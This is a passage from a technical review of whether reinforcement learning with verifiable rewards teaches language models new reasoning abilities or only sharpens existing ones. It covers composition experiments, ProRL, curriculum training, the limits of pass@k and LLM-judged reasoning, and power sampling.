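Sun and colleagues first tried GRPO with a reward of 1 if a program passed every test case and 0 otherwise. Each step used 48 puzzles, with 16 rollouts per puzzle. The model made no progress, as one would expect when nearly every group of rollouts contains only failures.

The researchers then gave partial credit, rewarding each program for the fraction of test cases it passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs passing every test. Progress may have stalled because a flawed program can score well. For example, a program that accepts only tapes beginning with the pattern will correctly reject every tape without the pattern.

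Using the two rewards one after the other worked. After a warm-up with partial credit, Sun and colleagues switched to the binary reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the roughly 346,000 programs the model wrote were fully correct. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the final model solved nearly 100% of the test puzzles.

Sun and colleagues call this "grokking". Researchers first used the term for networks that memorise their training examples and then, much later, suddenly begin to succeed on new ones. Here the model was failing on its training puzzles too, so the two cases are similar mainly in the long delay and sudden improvement.

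The model may have been learning throughout the long flat stretch. Under a binary reward, learning is slowest when successes are rarest. If the success rate grows by a constant percentage per step, it takes as long to climb from 0.01% to 1% as from 1% to 100%, and the first of those climbs looks flat on a chart with a linear scale. The puzzles' shared structure probably made the rise steeper, because a scanner that recovers from mismatches works for every pattern in the family.

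The same delayed jump occurred with a 14-billion-parameter model on the HAS puzzles, and with the 4-billion-parameter model on a different Manufactoria family. In the second case, performance collapsed when training continued after the jump. Sun and colleagues made the jump happen sooner by mixing earlier successful programs back into training, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. Showing the model which tests it had failed also made the jump happen sooner, but training became less stable.

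### How far the learned skill transfers

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues used BouncingSim, in which the model writes a program to predict where objects will be after bouncing inside a polygon. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 6,000 basic problems of six kinds, such as rotating containers, moving containers and gravity. The base model could already solve a few of these, so they used the binary reward from the start. After about 200 steps of little progress, the success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70%.

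The trained model succeeded 70–85% of the time on new problems at the basic level, 50–75% one level up, 15–50% two levels up, and less than 10% three levels up. It also succeeded 60–70% of the time on problems that combined two features it had met only separately, such as a moving container and gravity. Before training, it almost never succeeded on these.

After training, the model still solved almost none of the problems that called for a different kind of solution. In some of these, the starting conditions made an object bounce back and forth in a perfectly repeating cycle, and solving them required recognising the cycle.

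The success on combined problems contrasts with the results of *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers. That study trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to above 69% accuracy, but the models mostly failed on problems that needed two of those skills together. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine because a program can often join two modules without a new idea, while a mathematics problem may need a new line of argument.

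### Combining functions the model already knows

Yuan and colleagues studied combination more directly, with 25 functions that transform strings of letters, for instance by removing repeated letters or rotating the string. Each function had a meaningless name, such as func_16, so a model could not infer what the function did from its name.

In the first stage of the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saw the functions' definitions and worked out their outputs step by step. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct responses, deleted the definitions from the prompts and trained the model on the result, so that it had to memorise what each function did. In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names and had to predict the output of, say, func_2(func_16(x)). The reward was 1 for the right string and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers tested the model on combinations of functions that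 it had never seen combined in the second stage.

For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on the same two-function problems using rejection fine-tuning. The model attempts the problems, then learns to imitate only its correct responses, token by token. They repeated this cycle several times with fresh attempts.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
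| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The model in the top row applied single functions correctly about 90% of the time but usually failed to combine them. At that accuracy, applying one function after another would have solved about 81% of the two-function problems (0.9 × 0.9), but the model solved fewer than 25%.

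Yuan and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify responses to three-function problems. Over half of the responses from the model trained on single functions ignored the combination, and over a third misread how the functions were combined. The rejection fine-tuned model made similar errors. The model trained with reinforcement learning on two-function problems never ignored the combination, and most of its errors came from misapplying an individual function.

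The pass@k results depend on problem difficulty. On problems with one or two functions, the gap between the trained model and its starting model shrank as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found on standard benchmarks. On harder problems the gap widened, and with five functions the trained model led by 4 points at one attempt and by about 25 points at 1,024. A model that only produced old answers more often should lose its lead as attempts increase, so the widening gap is good evidence of new ability by the pass@k standard. Some researchers, however, would call any new combination of known steps sharpening.

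The skill of combining functions also carried over to Countdown, a task in which the model must reach a target number by combining given numbers with basic arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of Countdown by rejection fine-tuning, then ran reinforcement learning only on string problems that required combining functions. Its accuracy on three-number Countdown problems rose from about 17% to 35%. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised accuracy only to about 20%. A model that had learned to combine string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

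Other studies partly support these findings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills did not reliably help with combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary training problems in pairs, so that solving one required the answer to the other. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after training on the original problems. These are average scores, so they do not show whether coverage grew.

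In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tested whether such gains come only from handling longer problems. They represented each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems with more numbers and build solutions with tree shapes absent from its training. It learned balanced trees before lopsided ones and remained weak on one kind of lopsided tree.

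*Select and Improve* (2026) had a less favourable result on chained arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped only if the model had already seen worked examples of two-part chains. Without these examples, the model did not improve, even though it had every individual skill. The choice of training problems may explain the conflict with Yuan and colleagues, whose model trained on two-function problems that it could sometimes solve from the start. Chains of three to five parts may have been too hard for the model to solve even once.

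### Why imitating successes is not enough

In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, rejection fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both rewarded the model's own correct responses, but only reinforcement learning taught it to combine functions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) offer an explanation for this difference in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, based on a setting where they could check every step.

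In one experiment, researchers trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols using fixed rules. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another might replace "bc" with "a". Pretraining showed only single steps. During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to one symbol, and it received a reward only if that symbol was correct and the response was properly formatted. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, which was too few to write out every step of the harder problems. The model could solve those only with valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a", or with unusually economical use of the rules.

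The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts, although its training had not included any that hard. Early in training, the model mainly improved at single steps. Valid shortcuts became more common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500.

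Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then levelled off. It produced plenty of shortcuts, but most were invalid. GRPO's formula suggests why. Suppose n of the G rollouts for a problem succeed, and a particular shortcut appears in a of the successes and b of the failures. Adding up the advantages of all the rollouts that contain the shortcut gives

√(n(G − n)) × [ a/n − b/(G − n) ]

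GRPO encourages a shortcut only if it is more common among successes than among failures. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the 12 failures. The advantages of the rollouts that use the shortcut sum to −1.73, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the four successes, including the two that use the shortcut.

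Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logical circuits. The trained model found valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024 attempts. The shortcuts it learned also worked with new variable names and extended to one pattern that training had never required.

### Longer training on more kinds of problem

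ProRL tested whether much longer training on a wide range of problems could also build new ability. According to NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on about 136,000 problems: 40,000 in mathematics, 24,000 in programming, 25,000 in science, 37,000 logic puzzles and 10,000 tests of following instructions. The model could earn partial credit on the programming problems, logic puzzles and instruction-following tests.

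Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs, over eight consecutive runs. To keep the model exploring, NVIDIA sampled rollouts at a high temperature, skipped problems on which every rollout succeeded or every rollout failed, and penalised the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. When progress stalled or performance fell, it often replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the model, so the penalty would not keep pulling the model back to where it had started.

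Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science and 54.8 on logic puzzles. In the original ProRL paper, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported tasks that the trained model solved every time but the base model never solved, however many times they sampled it. Sun and colleagues give two-dimensional puzzles made of letters as the main example.

Wu and colleagues' less favourable results for ProRL also included large gains on certain puzzles. The two findings are consistent if new ability appears mainly where the base model is weak and training includes many suitable problems. The base model had already learned much mathematics from R1's outputs, and probably had less training on these puzzles. Better answer formatting, which Wu and colleagues corrected for, may account for part of the 54.8-point rise.

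NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports that both pass@1 and pass@k were still improving after more than 3,000 training steps. But NVIDIA later acknowledged that, after thousands of steps, progress had slowed and then stopped or begun to reverse.

### Teaching the model at the edge of its ability

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* tried to expand coverage in competition mathematics, where the evidence for sharpening is strongest. Its method repeats a cycle of three steps:

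1. The researchers give the model 256 attempts at each training problem, and sort the problems by how many attempts it needs for a first success.
2. A stronger model writes worked solutions to a few problems that the student solves only after many attempts or not at all, and the student learns to imitate them. Each cycle used between 20 and 43 solutions.
3. The student trains with ordinary GRPO on a chosen range of difficulty. If it fails most of the hardest problems, the range includes easier ones as well, so that some groups still contain successes.

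A little help can make a large difference to GRPO. If the worked solutions raise the student's success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 1%, the chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one success rises from about 0.16% to 15%.

The researchers ran three cycles on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then tested them on MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while standard RLVR lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, a base model had failed to solve a problem in 256 attempts. The trained versions solved 226 of these, but failed in 38 cases where the base versions had succeeded. ProRL, by contrast, had lost more problems than it gained.

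There are reasons to doubt the size of this effect. The base models scored surprisingly badly. One of them, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, had a pass@1 of 0% on AIME 2024. A tight limit on response length or a problem with extracting the answers could produce such scores, in which case some of the apparent new ability might come from shorter or tidier responses. The counts of unsolved problems also disagree with the benchmark scores in places. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores imply about 53, but the reported count is 86. Standard RLVR also beat the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks for Qwen3-8B.

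### What the successes have in common

In all of these experiments, the model had some way to earn a first reward. DELTA used partial credit, Yuan and colleagues used two-function problems that the model could sometimes solve, and the curriculum study used worked solutions. Partial credit was not enough in a harder Manufactoria family in DELTA, where the factory had to add marks to the front of the tape although the language only allows adding them at the back. The partial-credit score rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a program that passed every test.

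Easier problems can provide the first reward, but they have to exercise a skill that the harder problem needs. In another DELTA experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced partial credit with a sequence of easier puzzles. One model practised recognising colour patterns before moving on to HAS, which it mastered almost completely. Another practised reading the colours as binary numbers, in puzzles of similar difficulty, and made little progress on HAS.

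The model also needed the component skills. Yuan and colleagues' Countdown results show this, as does *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025). In that study, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model first learned component skills and then trained with reinforcement learning on problems that combined them. It scored 36.9% on a zero-shot test, which used kinds of problem absent from training, while a model that had only imitated solutions to combined problems scored 10.5%. Imitation did better on problems similar to those in training.

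Finally, training had to last long enough. The DELTA run would have looked like a failure if it had been stopped after 400 steps of binary reward. Abdulsalam and colleagues' model needed thousands of iterations before its shortcuts began to spread. But extra training alone is not enough, since it reduced coverage in Yue and colleagues' longer run on ordinary competition problems.

These conditions help explain why so many standard RLVR runs show only sharpening. Sun and colleagues point out that in a large mixed dataset, a model trains on any one hard problem only occasionally, and most of its successes come from easier ones. It may therefore never get the hundreds of steps of training on related problems that preceded the jump in DELTA.

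### Whether the ability came from outside

A defender of the sharpening view could object that these successes depended on outside help. Partial credit identifies the failures that came closest, a curriculum determines what the model practises, and a teacher's solutions demonstrate what to do. On this view, the new ability came from the people who designed the training, and ordinary RLVR remains as limited as Yue and colleagues found.

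Sun and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can either sharpen or discover, depending on the reward, the problems and the training procedure. They regard graded feedback as a natural part of programming, where test cases already exist. Their results support this view because the model never received a correct program through partial credit, which was based on the same tests as the binary reward and measured only how many of them a program passed. The model still almost never succeeded by the end of the warm-up, and its success rate then rose to nearly 100% with the binary reward alone.

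The objection is much stronger against the curriculum study, because its teacher did supply complete solutions. The researchers say that a model needs some outside structure when it fails every attempt. They argue that a few dozen solutions are far less than full distillation, and that reinforcement learning turns them into a reliable skill. That is plausible, but the study does not report how the models performed after seeing the teacher's solutions and before reinforcement learning. It therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from the solutions and how much from reinforcement learning.

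Yuan and colleagues can best answer the objection, because the second stage of their experiment used no partial credit and no demonstrations. Their choice of two-function problems did steer the model toward learning to combine functions, but rejection fine-tuning on the same problems taught it very little, so the difference must come from how reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are artificial and that they have not yet shown the same effect in mathematics, programming or science, where it is harder to separate skills or to know which ones a model already has.

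## What pass@k can and cannot show

Supporters of both claims rely on pass@k. Yue and colleagues treat a base model's success within 1,024 attempts as evidence that it already had the ability. Yuan and colleagues treat the trained model's lead over the base model, which widens up to 1,024 attempts, as evidence that the base model lacked the ability. Neither conclusion follows from the scores alone. A model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, fail 256 times on a problem it would have solved on the 300th attempt, or fail a long problem even though it can do each step.

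### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A 2024 AIME problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. In one attempt, Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus was a square and treated the origin as a point on the hyperbola, but still got the correct answer, 480. Pass@k counts this attempt as a success because the automatic check covers only the final answer.

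The example comes from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They argue that base models catch up at large k because extra attempts give them extra chances to be right by accident. Their alternative measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT) are correct. If d of n responses meet both conditions, then

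CoT-Pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−d, k) / C(n, k)

which is the usual pass@k estimate with d in place of the number of correct answers. Suppose a model gives 256 responses to a problem, and eight have the right answer but only two of those have sound reasoning. Pass@64 is then 0.90 and CoT-Pass@64 is 0.44.

Wen and colleagues had too many long solutions to check them all by hand, so they used a language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the judge. DeepSeek had distilled this 8-billion-parameter model from a later version of R1. The judge assessed each solution three times, and the researchers reported separate results for requiring one approval, a majority or all three. They also checked some verdicts on the hardest problems themselves.

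They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on the 2025 exam, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The gap was much smaller on MATH500 and AMC 2023, because the base model could already solve most of those problems with correct reasoning within a few attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva.

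Wen and colleagues also offer a reason why a reward for answers alone should improve reasoning. Let q be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for unsound reasoning. With many rollouts per problem, the average GRPO advantage is

(1 − q)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning, and −q(α − β)/σ for unsound reasoning

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, training favours sound reasoning on average. With q = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the two averages are about +1.46 and −0.36. An unsound rollout that happens to be right still gets +1.69, though, so training reinforces each lucky solution it meets. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct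 answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

The formula also doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning creates new ability or sharpens the use of old ability. It describes how sound reasoning becomes more common once the model produces some of it, and a supporter of the sharpening claim could accept all of that. The evidence for new ability is the gap at 1,024 attempts, which depends on the judge.

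### How much of the base model's success is luck

Guessing raises pass@k more when a problem has fewer possible answers. Someone who picked AIME answers at random from the 1,000 possible values would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a much worse case, a set of probability problems from the OMEGA benchmark whose test answers take only 30 different values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved all of them when given 8,192 attempts. Random choice among the 30 values would have a 99% chance of solving any one of them in 136 attempts, so the perfect score is almost no evidence of reasoning. For the same reason, *INFUSER* (2026) leaves multiple-choice benchmarks out of its pass@k comparison.

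The problem extends beyond such easy targets. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions from Llama and Qwen models step by step. Flawed solutions with correct answers made up a larger share on harder benchmarks, and they inflated pass@k more than they inflated the scores of methods that select a single answer. The models were older and did not write long chains of thought, so the rates may not carry over to current ones.

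Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that the base model might be guessing. Guessing is unlikely to explain their programming results. When they checked the mathematics problems that the base model rarely solved by hand, they found valid solutions to most of them. In a similar check of eight visual problems, they found that the original and trained models each produced valid solutions to seven. The curves for AIME 2024 also followed a similar pattern after they removed the problems that the base model could sometimes guess.

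These checks are appropriate for measuring coverage, because a model needs only one valid solution to show that it can solve a problem, even if most of its correct answers are accidents. But the AIME check covered only a handful of problems, and sorting solutions into valid and flawed hides borderline cases. One of the solutions that Yue and colleagues present as correct concerns the possessions of 900 townspeople. The model found the right equation after two failed tries, then gave one sum as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another as 805 instead of 905. It subtracted the second sum from the first, so the errors cancelled and the answer was right. Whether this solution passes depends on whether the grader is judging the method or requires every line to be true.

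### Whether the judge checks the reasoning

In September 2026, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo tested the judge directly in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* They took 720 correct solutions by two recent Qwen models to competition and school problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. They damaged each solution in four ways and asked three judges to assess every version, using Wen and colleagues' instructions with two added lines about language. One judge was the model Wen and colleagues had used, and the other two were larger. The table shows the percentage of solutions each judge approved.

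| Version of the solution | Original judge | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90 | 98 | 93 |
| One number changed mid-solution, answer right | 92 | 98 | 93 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted, answer right | 87 | 92 | 85 |
| Reasoning intact, final answer wrong | 71 | 34 | 18 |
| Same wrong answer inserted throughout | 62 | 54 | 25 |

Changing a number in the reasoning had no measurable effect on any judge's verdicts. The two larger judges did reject many wrong answers, but they rejected fewer when the wrong number also appeared throughout the reasoning, which suggests that they mostly checked whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. CoT-Pass@K already excludes wrong answers, so it needs a judge only to find bad reasoning behind right ones, and the judges almost never did this on these edits.

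This weakens Wen and colleagues' result without overturning it. A single altered number in a long solution is a much subtler fault than mistaking a rhombus for a square, and a reasonable grader might dismiss it as a slip. Qwen3.6, one of the judges, also approved only 61.6% of the correct answers from older Qwen2.5 models, compared with 94.8% of those from newer models. The lower rate may reflect real errors in the reasoning or a bias toward fuller, tidier solutions, and Taşaltı and colleagues leave open whether the original judge responds to form or to content. The gap on AIME therefore shows that the judge approved the trained model's reasoning more often, but not that this reasoning was more often valid.

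CoT-Pass@64 adds little to pass@64 for newer models. The average difference between the two measures was 4.1 points for the newer models tested, compared with 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models. The newer models had at most 9 billion parameters. None of the judges was among the strongest models available, so a better judge might find more errors in the reasoning.

Sound written reasoning is also an imperfect measure of ability. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that models can solve many Reasoning Gym tasks without writing any reasoning. On tasks such as manipulating a matrix, RLVR could raise accuracy while the written reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate results to check. A strict judge would mark that model down for skipping steps, even though it had improved at the task.

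### Unsolved at this k

When a model fails every attempt at a problem, its success rate, p, may be zero or merely low. As with Wu and colleagues' threshold, n failures out of n attempts put p below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so after 256 failures p is probably below about 1.2%. "Unsolvable" therefore means only "unsolved at this k". The difference matters for RLVR in particular because training samples each problem many times. The last column of the table gives the chance that a GRPO group of 16 rollouts would contain at least one success if p were at its upper limit.

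| Failed attempts | Upper limit on p | Chance of a success in 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% | 78% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 31% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 17% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 4.6% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% | 0.6% |

A base model that fails a problem 256 times could still produce a correct answer to reinforce in one out of six groups of training samples. If the trained model later solves that problem, sharpening is enough to explain it. After 8,192 failures, that explanation is much less plausible, although a long training run could still include a lucky success.

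Chance also distorts counts of problems gained and lost. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt. With 256 attempts per problem, it will miss about 28 of them. If the same model gets a second set of 256 attempts, it will solve about 20 of those 28 and miss about 20 that it solved the first time. A researcher who thought the second set came from a trained model would report 20 problems gained and 20 lost, even though the model had not changed. Real benchmarks contain fewer such borderline problems, but these are the ones most likely to be counted as gained or lost.

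More attempts reduce this uncertainty but also make a lucky guess more likely. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 because, at very large k, flawed reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer at least once. That limit is sensible for comparing training methods, but 32 failed attempts cannot establish that a model lacks an ability.

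Dragoi and colleagues propose to replace the number of attempts with a required level of reliability. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. If G(τ) is this share, then pass@k is a weighted average of it:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

At k = 1, every level of reliability τ has equal weight. At k = 256, 95% of the weight falls on values of τ below 1.2%, the same figure as the sampling bound, so pass@256 depends almost entirely on whether a model solves a problem at least very occasionally.

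Dragoi and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of OMEGA problem, then tested it on unfamiliar variants. On the probability problems, the base model beat the trained model at large k, but its coverage dropped sharply when they required success in just 2.5% of attempts. Across all five kinds, the base model solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of attempts and 1.1% in at least four-fifths. The trained model solved 22.7% and 12.0%.

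These results show that the base model's lead at large k consisted of very rare successes, but not that training created new ability. If RLVR raises the success rate on a problem from 2% to 50%, any threshold between those values will count the problem as solved only after training, even though the sharpening claim predicts the same increase. A reliability threshold measures how useful a model is and doesn't show where its ability came from.

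A model may also fail because it runs out of tokens before reaching an answer. Taşaltı and colleagues ran two Qwen3.5 models on the 2026 AIME with a limit of 16,384 tokens per response, which cut off 84–90% of the responses. With a limit four times as large, pass@64 rose from 40.0% to 96.7%. Pass@k does not distinguish a model that runs out of tokens from one that cannot solve the problem, so training that shortens a model's responses could appear to give it new ability.

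### Steps and whole problems

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole solution with probability 0.3^10, or about 6 times in a million, so its pass@256 is about 0.15%. If training raises the success rate at each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 35% of the time in a single attempt. The base model would need about 73,000 attempts to have the same chance of solving it at least once.

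Training made each step three times as likely and added no new kind of step, so it is accurate to call this sharpening at the level of steps. It is also accurate to say that a practically unsolvable problem became solvable, because the success rate over all ten steps rose by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, build their account of RLVR on this effect and count the result as new ability. In their example, the success rate on a five-step problem rises from 0.3^5 (0.24%) to 0.7^5 (17%). They write that a model with the lower rate would have zero successes in 128 attempts, but it would have a 27% chance of at least one. Ten such weak steps would put a problem reliably out of reach at that k, but five do not.

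To test the idea, they generated calculations in four invented notations, based on encrypted whole numbers, a simplified Enigma machine, knitting instructions and the moves of a Rubik's cube. In the Enigma version, a state is three letters, and the model combines two states by adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, wrapping around after Z. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO for 100 steps on 12,800 problems, each with a single operation. They tested the models on 800 problems with two to five operations, sampling 128 responses to each.

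Of the test problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% had a success rate of at least 12.5% after training. The average success rate on these newly solved problems was about 60%. A model with a true success rate of 2.3%, the upper limit after 128 failures, would reach 12.5% by luck less than once in a million tries, so the improvement is real. Each training problem had only one operation, so the models had never received a reward for a complete chain of operations.

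The experiments are less convincing about the mechanism. Wang and colleagues multiplied a model's success rates on the separate steps of each problem and found that the product correlated with the model's success rate on the whole problem, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96. But the two would also rise together if some notations were easier than others. A model also has to learn to write its answers in an unfamiliar notation, and the researchers accepted only exact matches. Average reward on the single-operation problems began near zero and rose quickly, so the models may have been learning the notation as well as becoming more reliable at steps they could already do.

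In Yuan and colleagues' experiment with string functions, the model had nearly mastered the individual functions but still had to learn to combine them as a separate skill. The algebra problems may have avoided this difficulty because each was a chain of similar operations that the models could work through one at a time. More reliable individual steps can therefore explain some newly solved problems, but not all of them.

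Training on single operations also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered, while the Qwen models mostly kept their skills. Because success rates multiply across steps, small losses matter in long problems. If the success rate on each of ten steps falls from 95% to 85%, the success rate on the whole problem falls from about 60% to 20%. A modest decline in basic skills could therefore look like a lost ability to solve some long problems.

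The choice of unit can settle the dispute by definition. If the unit is the token, all training is sharpening, even distillation from a much stronger model, because a base model gives every token some probability. Any large enough improvement in familiar steps counts as new ability if the unit is the whole problem. The useful cases fall between these two, where researchers can identify the steps and measure them before training. Abdulsalam and colleagues' shortcuts are a good example, because their model's pretraining data contained only single steps.

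### What a fair test must specify in advance

Researchers should first decide whether they are studying single steps or whole problems. To find out whether RLVR teaches new steps, they need to measure each step in the base model before training. They can test directly whether RLVR makes whole problems solvable, but a positive result may only mean that the model has become more reliable at steps it could already do.

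Researchers should also set separate standards for the base model's failure and the trained model's success. Suppose the base model must fail 4,096 times and the trained model must succeed at least once in 256 attempts. If the base model's true success rate on a problem is 0.02%, it has a 44% chance of failing all 4,096 times, and an unchanged model would then have about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Among 100 such problems, about two would look like new abilities. If the trained model instead has to succeed in 10% of its attempts, luck is no longer a plausible explanation. Testing a second set of responses from the base model would show how many gains and losses arise without training. The results should list individual problems, since a falling average can hide newly solved ones.

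The problems should be hard to solve by guessing, as programming problems with thorough tests are. If a judge must assess the reasoning, the researchers should specify beforehand which errors count. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend publishing how the judge responds to deliberately damaged solutions, and reporting ordinary pass@k beside the judged score at more than one token limit.

The prompt, answer format, token limit and sampling temperature can also determine whether the base model appears to solve a problem, and the best settings may differ between the base and trained models. Yue and colleagues found that their base model deteriorated at temperatures above 1.0 while the trained model stayed fairly stable, so a comparison at a high temperature would have made training look better than it was. Researchers can avoid this by tuning each model's settings on separate problems and fixing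 them before the test.

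## How much of the gain can be had without training the model

If RLVR only makes a base model's existing solutions more frequent, steering the model without training it should produce much of the same improvement. Researchers have tried changing how they sample responses, supplying the first word, and replacing a few of the model's tokens with those its trained version would choose. None of these methods changes the base model's weights, so any improvement must come from abilities the model already has or from information the method supplies, and it is often hard to tell which.

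Zhang and colleagues compared several of these interventions on one pair of models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, using GRPO on about 17,000 competition problems, after removing duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 AIME questions. They then tested it on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 responses per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%. The recovery rate of an intervention is the share of that rise it reproduces:

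R = (pass@1 with the intervention − pass@1 of the base model) / (pass@1 after RL − pass@1 of the base model)

An intervention that reached 14.66% would have a recovery rate of 50%. The rates for different interventions need not add up to 100%, because two interventions may fix the same failures. Small differences mean little, since the unchanged base model scored from about 8.2% to 10.3% in repeated runs.

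### Sampling from a sharper distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, took the sharpening claim literally. If a trained model is just a sharper version of its base model, they reasoned, one could write down the sharper distribution and sample from it. They used the power distribution

p_α(x) ∝ p(x)^α

where p(x) is the probability the base model gives to a whole response x. With α = 4, their preferred setting, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The method never checks an answer. As Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, explain, it relies on the base model's more probable responses being correct more often.

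Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole responses, while lowering the temperature sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose token A begins one possible response, with probability 0.4, and token B begins two, with probability 0.3 each. Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.6⁴, so it picks A only 16% of the time. Power sampling with an exponent of 4 weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so it picks A 61% of the time. It favours a first step that leads to one very probable response over a step that leads to many less probable ones.

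Nobody can compute p_α directly, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible response. Karan and Du instead used Metropolis–Hastings, a standard method for sampling from a distribution that is known only up to a constant. The sampler writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It replaces the old version x with the new version x′ with probability

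min( 1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)] )

where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current version is x. The sampler makes ten such attempts before moving to the next block. For responses of about 680 tokens, this takes nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and the total number of tokens grows with the square of the response's length.

The table gives single-attempt accuracy (%) on MATH500 and on HumanEval, the programming benchmark. The trained models learned only from MATH problems.

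| Model and benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

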